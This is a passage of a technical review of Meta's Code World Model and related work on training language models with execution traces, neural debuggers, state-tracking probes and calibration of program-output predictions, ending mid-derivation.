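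In 45% of the sessions, the agent had to repair a fault that the researchers had introduced, for example by swapping two variables, deleting a return statement or changing an operator. They used only faults that made a previously passing test fail. In the other 55%, the agent had to fix a real problem that users had reported on GitHub. The researchers kept failed sessions as well as successful ones because they wanted the model to learn how the environment responds, even when the agent's plan was bad. CWM learned to predict both the agent's commands and the environment's replies, but training ignored its errors on a random half of the replies because the replies were often similar.

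### Where the data enter training

CWM's pre-training used 8 trillion tokens of mostly English text, about 30% of it code. Mid-training added another 5 trillion tokens, in documents of up to 131,000 tokens, up from 8,000 in pre-training. Traces and agent sessions made up 30% of this stage, or about 1.5 trillion tokens including repeats. Other code made up 40%, and the remaining 30% was the same kind of data as in pre-training, since leaving it out lowered the model's scores on standard tests. The other code included examples from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Many of these gave a proof's current state, one step of the proof and the resulting state, much like an execution trace.

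After mid-training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens, then used reinforcement learning on software repairs, programming contests and mathematics problems. They rewarded the model for code that passed its tests and for correct mathematical answers. If a repair failed, the reward depended on how closely the change resembled the real one. They did not reward accurate traces. To stop the model from losing what it had learned, they repeated some of the mid-training data during fine-tuning and some of the fine-tuning data during reinforcement learning.

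### What each kind of data added

To find out what the new data contributed, the team ran an ablation with smaller models of 8 billion parameters. They pre-trained one model on 6 trillion tokens, then trained four copies of it on another trillion tokens each, using a different mixture of data for each copy. The first mixture had none of the new data. The second included records of pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project on GitHub. The third added execution traces, and the fourth added agent sessions.

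| Special data in mid-training | CruxEval-O | CruxEval-I | Surprise at correct patches | Surprise at agent sessions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

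In CruxEval-I, the other half of the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, the model has to find an input that gives a stated output. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. The two "surprise" columns give the negative log-likelihood of correct solutions to SWE-bench problems and of records of agents working on those problems. This value is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the text. The team measured the SWE-bench scores after a further round of fine-tuning, and everything else immediately after mid-training.

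Training on traces raised CruxEval-O scores by 29 points and CruxEval-I scores by about 6, but had no meaningful effect on SWE-bench Verified, where the 0.2-point difference is one problem. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed traces into general fine-tuning data, CruxEval-O scores rose by only 2.4 points. Scale probably explains much of the gap between the two CruxEval-O gains, and the natural-language traces may also have taught the smaller models related to CWM to reason through a program in prose.

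Agent sessions raised the SWE-bench score by 3.7 points, or about 18 problems. Chance can easily move a score of this size by a point or two on 500 problems, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The sessions also helped the model predict the records of other agents much better, as expected, since the two kinds of text are alike.

*SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models, and that more than half of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. These faults matter less for the ablation than for a ranking of rival products, because the four models shared the same pre-training and were scored on the same tests, and Meta had kept the benchmark's projects out of the agent data.

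Maharaj and colleagues' conclusion from this ablation, that execution data help with coding, holds for the agent sessions but not for the traces alone. One likely reason is that an agent working on a SWE-bench problem can run the code, so it has less need to predict what the code will do. The team added the data in only one order, and no model had agent sessions without traces, so the experiment can't rule out that the traces made the agent sessions more useful. The ablation also stopped before reinforcement learning, although one of Meta's main hopes was that the data would give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

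### Jumping through a program

CWM follows a program line by line, but programmers looking for a fault rarely do. They use a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line, shows the variables and moves on by as little or as much as they ask. Meta's researchers imitated a debugger by manually steering CWM's trace predictions. In their example, CWM correctly simulated a program that counts the letter r in "strawberry", and the user could ask for the next line, print the variables or leave the current function. To leave a function, however, CWM still had to write out the rest of that function's trace.

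Beck and colleagues trained models, which they call neural debuggers, to make such jumps directly. In CWM's traces, the action is the next line to run, which the model has to predict. In a neural debugger, the action is a command from the user, such as "step over", and the model predicts the resulting program state. Each state consists of the event type, the source line, and the local variables or the return value.

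To define where each command leads, Beck and colleagues arrange the states of a run in a tree, so that the states of an inner function sit below the line that called it. Take a function g that calls f and adds 1 to the result:

```
def g(m):
    t = f(m)
    return t + 1
```

The state tree for g(4) looks like this, with the loop in f left out:

```
call    def g(m):            m = 4
line    t = f(m)             m = 4
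    call    def f(n):            n = 4
    line    s = 0                n = 4
    ...
    line    return s             n = 4, s = 4, i = 3
    return  return s             gives 4
line    return t + 1         m = 4, t = 4
return  return t + 1         gives 5
```

Suppose that the program has paused at the line t = f(m). The commands lead to these states:

| Action | Rule | Next state |
|---|---|---|
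| Step into | the next state in the run | start of f, with n = 4 |
| Step over | the next state at the same level | line "return t + 1", with t = 4 |
| Step return | the point where the current function returns | g returns 5 |
| Breakpoint at "return s" | the first later state at that line, at any level | last line of f, with s = 4 and i = 3 |
| Continue | the end of the program | an exit code: normal, error or never (an infinite loop) |

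A model that always steps into functions reproduces the full trace. Stepping over f from this point skips the 13 states inside it, so the model has to give t = 4 without writing them out. For g(1000), the same command would skip 2,005 states, and the answer would be just as short. The model would have to find a shortcut, such as the repetition every 42 passes, or guess.

The training data came from CWM's traces of functions and repositories. Beck and colleagues moved through each state tree with randomly chosen commands rather than imitating how programmers debug, because they expect a coding agent to choose the commands in future. Half the time they drew from all five commands, and half the time only from "step into" and "step over", because repeated jumps would reach the end too soon. This produced about 100 billion tokens from functions and 15 billion from repositories, including backward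 runs. They used these data to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter CWM on 50 billion tokens and to train 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 50 or 150 billion.

### How accurate are the jumps?

Beck and colleagues tested each command on 800 unseen trajectories and counted a prediction as correct only if the whole state matched. The fine-tuned 32B model was more than 90% accurate on each of "step into", "step over", "step return" and "breakpoint". All the models predicted steps more accurately than longer jumps. After the same 50 billion tokens of training, the 1.8B model was about 5 points behind the larger one on steps and more than 15 points behind on jumps. Training on 150 billion tokens closed much of both gaps.

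Most errors were in the values of variables or in what a function returned. The models nearly always predicted the right type of event, and usually the right line. In a jump across f, for example, they would typically predict correctly that the program stops at "return s", and any mistake would more often be in the value of s.

The CruxEval problems are a harder test because the model has to jump across the whole function at once. For output prediction, Beck and colleagues used either "step return" or a breakpoint at the function's return line. For input prediction, they used a backward command that goes from the returned value to the arguments.

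| Model | Training on debugger data | Input | Output, step return | Output, breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, from scratch | 50 billion tokens | 40.7% | 34.4% | 44.9% |
| 1.8B, from scratch | 150 billion tokens | 53.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| 32B, fine-tuned from CWM | 50 billion tokens | 66.5% | 77.9% | 83.2% |

The breakpoint prompt names the line at which the function returns, which helps the model reach its score of 83.2%. If a function has two return lines, naming the second reveals that the program did not stop at the first. The "step return" prompt has no such hint, so its score of 77.9% is fairer to compare with other models. In CWM's own format, the original model scored 58.1% when it had to give the return value at once, so training on jumps added about 20 points. The 77.9% is within 10 points of the 87.7% that CWM scores when it writes out the full trace.

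Beck and colleagues also varied the length of the jump by first showing the model some of the intermediate states. Accuracy fell as the model skipped a larger share of the run, and it fell faster for the small models. This probably explains why the 32B model got over 90% of jumps right in the first test but only 77.9% on CruxEval, since many jumps in the first test started partway through a function. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the model could make several attempts. Beck and colleagues suggest that a model might use its own uncertainty to decide when to jump or go step by step, but they did not test this.

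### Running a program backwards

Some ordinary debuggers can step backwards, but only through a run they have already recorded. A neural debugger can start from any state and predict what might have come before it. Beck and colleagues train this inverse execution by reversing the state tree, so the model can also step backwards into or over a function. One backward command goes straight from a function's result to its arguments. They leave out backward breakpoints.

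Most programs have only one possible next state at each step, but a state may have many possible previous states. In the function f, if s is 5 after the line s = (3*s + i) % 7 and i is 2, then s must have been 1 before, because no other number from 0 to 6 gives 5. But if we only know that f returned 4, then n could have been 4, 6, 7, 29, 33 or 38, or any of these plus a multiple of 42. If we also know that i ended at 3, n must have been 4.

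A model can therefore give a good answer that differs from the one in the recorded run. On CruxEval's input problems, the 32B model named the recorded input 23.1% of the time, but 66.5% of its answers produced the right output when Beck and colleagues ran the function on them. Beck and colleagues warn that their other tests of backward commands understate how well the models do, because they compare predictions only with the recorded state. On these tests, accuracy was lower than for forward commands but improved throughout training.

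When several predecessors are possible, the model learns a probability for each, based on the inputs in its training data. If a function returned 4, a model trained mostly on small inputs will give n = 4 a higher probability than n = 4,000,000, even if both are equally good answers. This is useful for suggesting plausible test inputs, one of the uses Beck and colleagues have in mind, but less useful for finding the unusual input that makes a program fail.

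## How accurately do these models simulate a program, and where do they go wrong?

CWM can answer a CruxEval-O problem in four ways, which differ in how much it writes before the answer. For single-step prediction, the prompt puts the marker for a return where the marker for the next line would normally go, so CWM has to give the return value at once. It can also answer directly in ordinary text, after seeing a few solved examples. In full trace prediction it writes out every action and state, and in its reasoning mode it works through the problem in prose. *CWM* has scores for all four, both for the finished model and for the version before reinforcement learning:

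| How CWM answers | Before reinforcement learning | Finished model | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step prediction | 59.1% | 58.1% | very few |
| Direct answer in ordinary text | 67.8% | 66.6% | very few |
| Full trace prediction | 87.3% | 87.7% | 497 |
| Reasoning in prose | 83.3% | 94.3% | 1,164 |

Before reinforcement learning, writing a full trace was CWM's most accurate method, four points ahead of reasoning in prose. Reinforcement learning then added 11 points to prose and almost nothing to traces, as expected, since Meta did not reward accurate traces. The results before and after reinforcement learning also used different sampling settings, but these probably can't explain an 11-point gain for prose alone. Prose uses more than twice as many tokens as a trace. Its likely advantage is that the model can recheck a step or spell out a string letter by letter, whereas a trace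 gives each state only once.

### Small errors over many steps

Meta's researchers also compared the traces CWM wrote with recordings of the real runs. On CruxEval functions, 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the actions matched exactly. On held-out functions similar to its training data, 96.4% of the states and 98.0% of the actions did.

Even at rates like these, most long runs can fail. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. It then completes a run of T steps without error with probability p^T. At 98% per step, it completes 36% of 50-step runs, and its chance of success falls to half after about 34 steps. That takes about 69 steps at 99% and about 690 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the model complete runs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

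CWM does much better than this formula seems to predict. Its average CruxEval trace has about 20 rows, judging by the token counts. At 96.9% per state, it would get all 20 right only about 53% of the time, yet it gave the right output 88% of the time in the same test. Much of the gap probably comes from how Meta measured the match rates. After one mistake, later rows often fail to match too, so a single error can count several times. The p in the formula should be the accuracy of a step when all earlier steps are correct. An 88% success rate over 20 rows implies a p of about 99.4%.

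Even with the right p, real programs don't meet the formula's assumptions. Some programs are much harder than others. A model that makes no mistakes on nine programs out of ten and gets 80% of steps right on the tenth averages 98% per step, but it completes about 90% of 50-step runs, not the 36% the formula gives. Uneven difficulty within a program has the opposite effect. A model that always fails on one step of a 50-step run and gets the other 49 right also averages 98%, but it never completes the run.

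A simulator can recover from a mistake if the program overwrites the wrong value before using it, and a model might also learn to correct its own mistakes. In *WorldTUI*, Edwardsson (2026) tried to teach this to a 360-million-parameter model that imitates a computer terminal by predicting how the screen changes after each key press, with no real computer behind it. In long sessions, a mistake in a filename would spread through everything that followed. Edwardsson let the model run a few events ahead, and when the resulting screen was only slightly wrong, he trained it to fix the screen at the next key press. He used a correction only if the missing words had appeared earlier on a real screen or in the user's typing, to avoid training the model to make things up. After three rounds and some extra training data, the model passed 38 of his 47 tests, up from 24. CWM's training traces are recordings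 of real runs, so they contain no examples of a simulator correcting its own mistake.

### Traces that run out of room

Rahmani tested CWM on CruxEval-O and on 723 cases built from HumanEval to find out what goes wrong in its traces, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. HumanEval normally tests code writing, but here CWM had to predict what the functions return. It got 85.0% of CruxEval-O right, slightly below Meta's own figure, and 91.4% of the HumanEval cases. On CruxEval-O, 0.8% of the traces hit the token limit before reaching an answer. On HumanEval, 4.1% hit the limit, almost as many as the 4.5% that finished with a wrong answer.

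At about 23 tokens a row, 8,000 tokens is enough to trace f up to about n = 170. Nested loops use up the limit much faster. A function that compares each character of a 30-character string with itself and every later character runs its inner loop 465 times, which is too many to trace in 8,000 tokens.

Some overlong traces are a sign of a different mistake. One of the CruxEval-O functions that hit the limit contains this loop:

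```
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

The program does finish, since the benchmark gives the function's output as [-2, 4, -4]. Rahmani classes it as an infinite loop in which a list grows as the program iterates over it, but in Python, numbers[index:] makes a copy, which stays the same length while the original grows. CWM seems to have simulated a loop that never ended, in which case a higher token limit would not have helped.

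Models that simulate code in prose also struggle with longer and harder problems. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on problems from 40 algorithmic tasks such as sorting and finding routes through a graph. Each model wrote a program and then worked out its output in prose, and 17.4% of the answers were right. When Python ran the same programs, 48.8% were right, and the gap widened as the problems got harder. Because both methods used the same programs, nearly all of the gap comes from the simulation. In 1.6% of cases, the simulation gave the right answer although the program did not, perhaps because the model fell back on reasoning about the problem. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, so we can infer little from these scores about what the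 strongest can do.

### Strings

Strings made up 46% of the outputs on CruxEval-O but 73% of the failures in which CWM finished the trace and gave a wrong answer. Based on Rahmani's counts, CWM was wrong on about 22% of the problems with string outputs and 7% of the others. Lists accounted for 25% of the outputs and 9% of the failures, and CWM got every dictionary right. On HumanEval, strings made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the failures, though CWM gave only 32 wrong answers. Many of the functions are short. For one that reverses a string and keeps the digits, CWM answered "61452" instead of "641524".

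To separate the type of data from the structure of the program, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another, so that each works on the result of the one before. He tested seven types of data other than strings, including numbers, lists and sets, with ten programs of each type, all nested five deep. CWM got all 70 right. For strings, he first tested 25 functions one at a time and kept the 15 that CWM handled at least 90% of the time. Its average on these was 95.3%. He then made 100 random combinations at each depth:

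| Functions nested | Expected if errors were independent | CWM's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

CWM does far worse than the middle column, which applies the p^T formula to the 95.3% average. One reason may be that the functions produce strange strings. One function inserts a separator between adjacent letters, turning "qgjucy" into something like "q-g-j-u-c-y", and another alternates capital and small letters. The next function then has to process the result.

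Rahmani's explanation is that CWM does not see individual characters. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, joins characters that often appear together, and the same characters can end up in different tokens depending on what surrounds them. One CruxEval-O function splits the text "a-.-.b" wherever the separator "-." occurs. By itself, "-." is a single token. Inside "a-.-.b", the tokenizer makes the cuts in different places:

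a | - | .- | . | b

The separator occurs twice in the text, but the token for the separator alone never appears in the tokenized version. The correct output is the list 'a', '', 'b', with an empty string between the two separators, but CWM gave 'a', '-', 'b'. To split the text correctly, it would have to recover the characters in each token and put them back together.

This fits the failures well, but the comparison between strings and other data doesn't isolate the effect of data type, because many of the string functions also do more work per step. They change every character of the text in a single line, whereas the functions for other types do very little, such as doubling a number, dropping the first item of a list or returning "x and True". A fairer test would have compared them with, for example, functions that change every item of a list.

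Rahmani also rewrote the programs that CWM had got wrong. He gave intermediate results their own variables, so they would appear in the trace, and replaced some string methods with loops that go through the text one character at a time. Scores rose from 85.0% to 90.4% on CruxEval-O, but by only 3 to 5 points on the nested string functions. Because he rewrote only the failures, scores could not fall, and some of the gain may come from giving CWM a second attempt. The loops also make traces longer, so some rewritten programs hit the token limit. Other mistakes, such as getting wrong what a Python method does, have little to do with tokenization and would remain even if CWM read text one character at a time.

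### Keeping track of shuffled variables

String errors can appear in very short programs. To see how well CWM keeps track of a long run, Rahmani used a test in which each line only rearranges the values of the variables. With three variables, such a program might be:

```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b, c = b, c, a
a, b, c = c, b, a
```

The second line sets a, b and c to 2, 3 and 1, and the third sets them to 1, 3 and 2. Rahmani used five variables and between 8 and 128 such lines. No value is permanently lost, so a mistake stays in the state unless a later mistake happens to undo it. This is close to the assumption behind p^T that the model never recovers from a mistake.

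CWM's accuracy fell sharply as the programs got longer, and it collapsed beyond 64 lines. GPT-5, which had to reply with only the final values, also got worse on longer programs. Rahmani found that in its traces, CWM usually updated the variables correctly for the line it had written, but had written the wrong line. He then used teacher forcing for the actions, supplying the correct line at each step and leaving CWM to write only the states. CWM was then still 90% accurate after 128 lines, or about one mistake in every 1,200 state updates if no error is ever undone.

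CWM's failures at choosing the next line are surprising, because these programs have no loops or conditions and the next line is always the one below. One possible cause, which Rahmani did not test, is that some lines are repeated. Five variables can be arranged in only 120 ways, so a program with 128 such lines must repeat at least one. If the lines are random, a repeat is more likely than not by the 14th line. A model that searches for the line it just ran and copies the one after it will sometimes find the wrong occurrence of a repeated line.

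Most lines in ordinary code differ from one another, so this problem may be much rarer there. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that their models with the dynamic scratchpad, which keeps only the current state, chose the right next line 99.5% of the time on CruxEval functions. Before training on traces, the same Llama model, prompted to predict the next state, got the whole state right only 10.6% of the time.

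Rahmani argues that CWM can follow the variables for so long because it writes them all down after every line, which turns one long problem into many short ones. This also makes its traces use many tokens. Writing the state less often would shorten them, but the model would then have to carry the values internally for longer, which is difficult for Transformers. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems and colleagues (2026) trained models on similar permutation programs, using print statements to reveal some of the states. A linear recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, learned to track the variables reliably in these programs.

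Siems and colleagues add that ordinary code is harder to simulate than their test, because a model can't always work out a single correct state. For example, a program may branch on a random number or on the reply from an outside service, or the model may skip over a long loop to save computation. The model then has to assign a probability to each possible state.

### Does the model represent the state, or only the format?

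A full trace writes out the program's state, so CWM can look up most values instead of remembering them. It may therefore have learned what traces look like without learning much about what programs do. Its traces are in the right format 99.6% of the time and give the right output 88% of the time, so it has learned the format better than the content. But it must at least be computing each new value before writing it, because a model that had learned only the format could not produce the right values for most functions it had never seen.

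It is harder to tell whether a model keeps track of values that nobody has written down. *Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that language models pick up statistical patterns in code and only appear to track a program's state. On this view, the appearance should break down when code departs from familiar patterns. The paper offers no new experiment to support this. Testing it means examining a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the hidden states.

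Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training example gave five pairs of starting and finishing grids, followed by a program of six to ten instructions that turns each starting grid into its finishing grid. The training text never included the grid's intermediate states. By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

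While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard recorded its hidden states. They trained probes to predict where the robot would be after each instruction, relative to its start, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe scored 82.3% on a combined measure of the three. Probe accuracy rose with the share of correct programs over the second half of training. (Many things improve during training, so the correlation by itself is weak evidence.)

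The hidden states might contain only a record of the starting grids and the instructions so far, and a probe trained on the robot's true positions could learn to run the instructions itself. One common check, used for example in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and see whether it still succeeds. Jin and Rinard point out that this check would not rule out the problem here, because random labels have no connection with the instructions, so even a probe that could run programs would fail to predict them.

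The researchers changed what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, every instruction gets a new meaning. For example, "turn right" makes the robot move forward. They worked out where the robot would go under the new rules and trained new probes to predict its path from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a record of the instructions, the probes should learn the new rules as easily as the real ones.

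| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Probe accuracy fell whenever the instructions' meanings changed, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents something about the real state. But the strongest probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, so it could predict the state almost as well under rules the model had never learned. The drop was larger when all the meanings changed, but that version is also harder, because four of the five instructions turn the robot instead of two. The results suggest that the model partly represents the state and also contains a good record of the instructions.

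Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state after instructions that the model had not yet written. One step ahead, their best probe scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% from assuming that the true current state would not change. Two steps ahead, the probe scored 77.3%, against 75.6% for the same assumption. They take the probe's slower decline as a sign that the model plans ahead, but its two-step lead is small. The programs also have no loops, conditions or variables, so the model never had to determine which instruction runs next. A follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), uses the same grid world and treats the intermediate states as hidden causes of the text, which gives a formal account of what a successful probe shows.

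### Information that a model holds but may not use

A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 16 ordinary models, using 24,300 short Python programs whose answer is always a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to find the answer. They also moved the hidden state from that layer into a new prompt that contained the question but not the code, and ran the model's remaining layers to see whether they produced the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could find the answer on average 10.7 layers before the model could produce it from the moved state, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. In the other models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42%.

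They then compared programs that use a loop with programs that write out the same steps one after another. The probe found the answer at about the same depth for both, and the two differed only afterwards, as the model turned the answer into a usable form. The test has a weakness, because a hidden state moved into an unfamiliar prompt might fail for reasons unrelated to the original computation. It also covers only the final answer, so it does not show whether the model went through the intermediate states to get there.

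The evidence is weaker still on real Python. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports on probes meant to read a variable's final value from four code models. In three of the models, the probes did about three times as well as guessing among all the values in the test, but no better than guessing among the few values already in the prompt. For a variable set to 3 and later to 5, such a probe might be detecting only that both numbers appear in the text.

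Changing a hidden state and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B this way on a task where the model had to track whether a file was locked. A probe could read the file's status from the hidden states almost perfectly. The researchers then took pairs of prompts that differed in the file's status and copied part of the hidden state from one to the other. Copying the part that the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answer. Copying the average difference between the two kinds of prompt changed the answer about as much as copying the whole hidden state at that position. The model therefore did use an internal record of the file's status, but it was different from the one the most accurate probe had found.

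Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used similar interventions on Gemma and Llama models that had to track things whose properties change. They found a small group of attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens, that pass on the updated link between a thing and its property and use it when answering a question. This is good evidence that ordinary models have some machinery for updating a state, rather than only appearing to update it. But the details of the mechanism differ between the two model families, and it has been shown for links between things and properties, not for arithmetic on variables over many lines of code.

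No published study seems to have probed a trace-trained model. The most useful experiment would probe two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data included traces, looking for values that neither copy has output. Meta trained such pairs at 8 billion parameters for its ablation. But it released only versions of CWM from after mid-training, when the model had already been trained on traces, so outside researchers can probe CWM but have no matching model without traces for comparison.

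## Are the predictions of trace-trained models calibrated?

No published study seems to have measured the calibration of a model trained on line-by-line traces. CWM's scores show how often its predictions are right overall, but someone with a program that nobody has run also needs to know how far to trust a particular prediction. The way these models learn gives some reason to expect good calibration on code like their training data, and less reason to expect it on other code. Studies of other language models' calibration on code have had mixed results.

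### Scoring a set of credences

Suppose a model predicts the outputs of 100 programs. On 50 of them it gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and gets 40 right, or 80%. On the other 50 it gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and gets 30 right, or 60%. The model is calibrated on the second group but overconfident on the first.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

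ECE = 50/100 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 50/100 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't show which of its answers are right. This model was right on 70 of 100 programs, so its ECE would have been zero if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.7. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to separate calibration from discrimination, which means giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The person who always gives each possible value of f a probability of 1/7 has the same problem.

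The Brier score is sensitive to both. It takes the difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and averages over all the answers, so lower is better. In the example:

- answers held at 0.9: 40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² = 8.5
- answers held at 0.6: 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6² = 12.0
- Brier score: 20.5 / 100 = 0.205

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 would produce a Brier score of 0.21, so the model's score of 0.205 is only slightly better. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) uses a skill score, the fraction by which a model improves on that constant guess. Here it is (0.21 − 0.205) / 0.21, or about 0.02. The paper mentions that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. If the model lowered its 0.9s to 0.8, its Brier score would fall to 0.200 and its skill score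 would rise to just under 0.05.

### Why next-token training rewards calibration

During training, a language model pays a penalty at each token equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the next token is y with frequency p(y) and the model gives it probability q(y), the average penalty is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

and the excess over the best possible penalty is

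L(q) − L(p) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. If a token comes next 80% of the time, a model that gives it 0.8 pays 0.50 on average. A model that gives it 0.99 pays 0.93, because the rare misses cost so much, and one that gives it 0.6 pays 0.59.

In the trace of a deterministic program, each possible next value has probability 0 or 1, so a model with unlimited computation would minimize its loss by giving the right value probability 1 every time. A real model can't work out every program, so it minimizes its loss by predicting how often each value occurs among the cases it can't tell apart. Suppose it can recognize that f returns a remainder after division by 7 but can't follow the loop. Over many values of n, its average loss is lowest if it gives each of the seven possible results probability 1/7. Putting 0.94 on one result and splitting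 the rest among the other six would about double that loss.

The same reasoning applies to the overconfident model in the example. If the predictions it makes with 0.9 confidence are correct 80% of the time, changing them all to 0.8 lowers its penalty. Training therefore pushes it toward 0.8, provided that the network can make the adjustment and has not memorized its training text. The best evidence that this works comes from single-token predictions. Spiess and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy for Codex, OpenAI's early code model, as it completed code one token at a time, and found it well calibrated.

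The argument for calibration applies to CWM's probability for each token in a trace when everything before it is correct, because the training traces are recordings of real runs. It hardly applies to the return value in single-step prediction, because in a real trace a function's first line follows the call, so CWM would seldom have seen a return there. It applies better to the neural debuggers of Beck and colleagues, which were trained with a logarithmic loss on the results of many millions of jumps straight to a function's return.

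### Where the guarantee lapses

This kind of calibration holds on average over the training data. Suppose that three-quarters of the predictions to which a model assigns a probability of 0.9 are about simple list functions and are right 98% of the time, while the rest are about nested string functions and are right 66% of the time. Overall, 90% are right, so the model is calibrated at 0.9, but it is overconfident for a user who asks only about nested string functions. Training would eventually correct this if the model could tell the two kinds of prediction apart and saw enough of both, but it would not do so for kinds of program that are rare or missing in the training data.

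Reinforcement learning removes the penalty. Meta gave CWM a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and −1 for a wrong one. A model that considers one answer 80% likely and another 20% likely gets an average reward of 0.6 if it always gives the likelier answer. If it instead gives each answer as often as it considers it likely, it is right 68% of the time and its average reward is 0.36. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards 1, whatever the evidence for it. Meta adjusted the algorithm to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model's choices narrow too far, but did so to keep the model exploring, not to keep its probabilities accurate.

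*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.315 on four code-writing benchmarks for a model trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Meta adapted for CWM. A calibration method reduced this to 0.138 with about the same accuracy. These figures don't include the model's calibration error before reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much of the error the training caused. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length stated their confidence more accurately than models that were not, which is the opposite of what the reward argument suggests. The argument and the finding can both be true, because the reward makes a model commit to an answer, while long reasoning leaves a written record of doubts and corrections that the model can use when asked how confident it is.

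Reinforcement learning barely changed CWM's accuracy on traces, and Meta did not reward that accuracy. It may also have barely changed the probabilities CWM assigns in trace format, but stable accuracy doesn't establish this, because a model's probabilities can become much more extreme while its top answers stay the same.

Sampling settings also change the probabilities, even when the model stays the same. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Meta tested CWM at a temperature of 0.6, which turns a choice between 0.8 and 0.2 into one between 0.91 and 0.09. Meta also used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 95%. With two possible tokens, these settings together always select a token that the model gives a probability above about 85%, so an alternative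 with a probability of 10% would never appear in the samples.

### Three ways to read a credence

The most direct way to get a credence from a trace-trained model is to read the probability it gives the return value in single-step prediction. For f(1000), we give the model the code and the call, then read the probability of each digit from 0 to 6 where the return value goes. This takes very little compute and gives a probability for every possible answer. If a value spans several tokens, its probability is the product of the token probabilities. Some studies use the average instead, which is usually much higher. For example, ten tokens at 0.95 each have an average of 0.95, but the probability of all ten together is about 0.60. Spiess and colleagues tested both the product and the average.

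Alternatively, one can sample many full traces and count how many end in each value. If 80 of 100 traces of f(1000) end in 3, the credence in 3 is 80%. This takes far more compute, and the estimate is noisy. If the true credence is 80%, the estimate will typically fall between 67% and 93% with ten samples, and between 76% and 84% with a hundred. The traces must also be sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, or the share will reflect the settings as well as the model. *TrAC* (2026) also points out that a unanimous vote gives the same confidence to a solid answer and to a mistake the model makes every time. CWM's tokenizer errors may be such repeated mistakes.

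A person can also ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model that answers questions, including one whose probabilities the provider keeps hidden, but it is unclear where the number comes from. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a model that is 100% confident of one answer and, when asked again, 95% confident of a different one. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning from confidence stated after it, because the later number can draw on that reasoning. CWM's trace format has no place for a stated percentage, so a person would have to ask for one in ordinary text, and the answer might be a poor guide to the probabilities in CWM's traces.

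### Why the first two should agree

A full trace of a run that halts ends in exactly one return value. If q(trace) is the model's probability for a whole trace, its probability for the return value y should therefore be

q(y) = Σ q(trace), summed over all traces that end in y.

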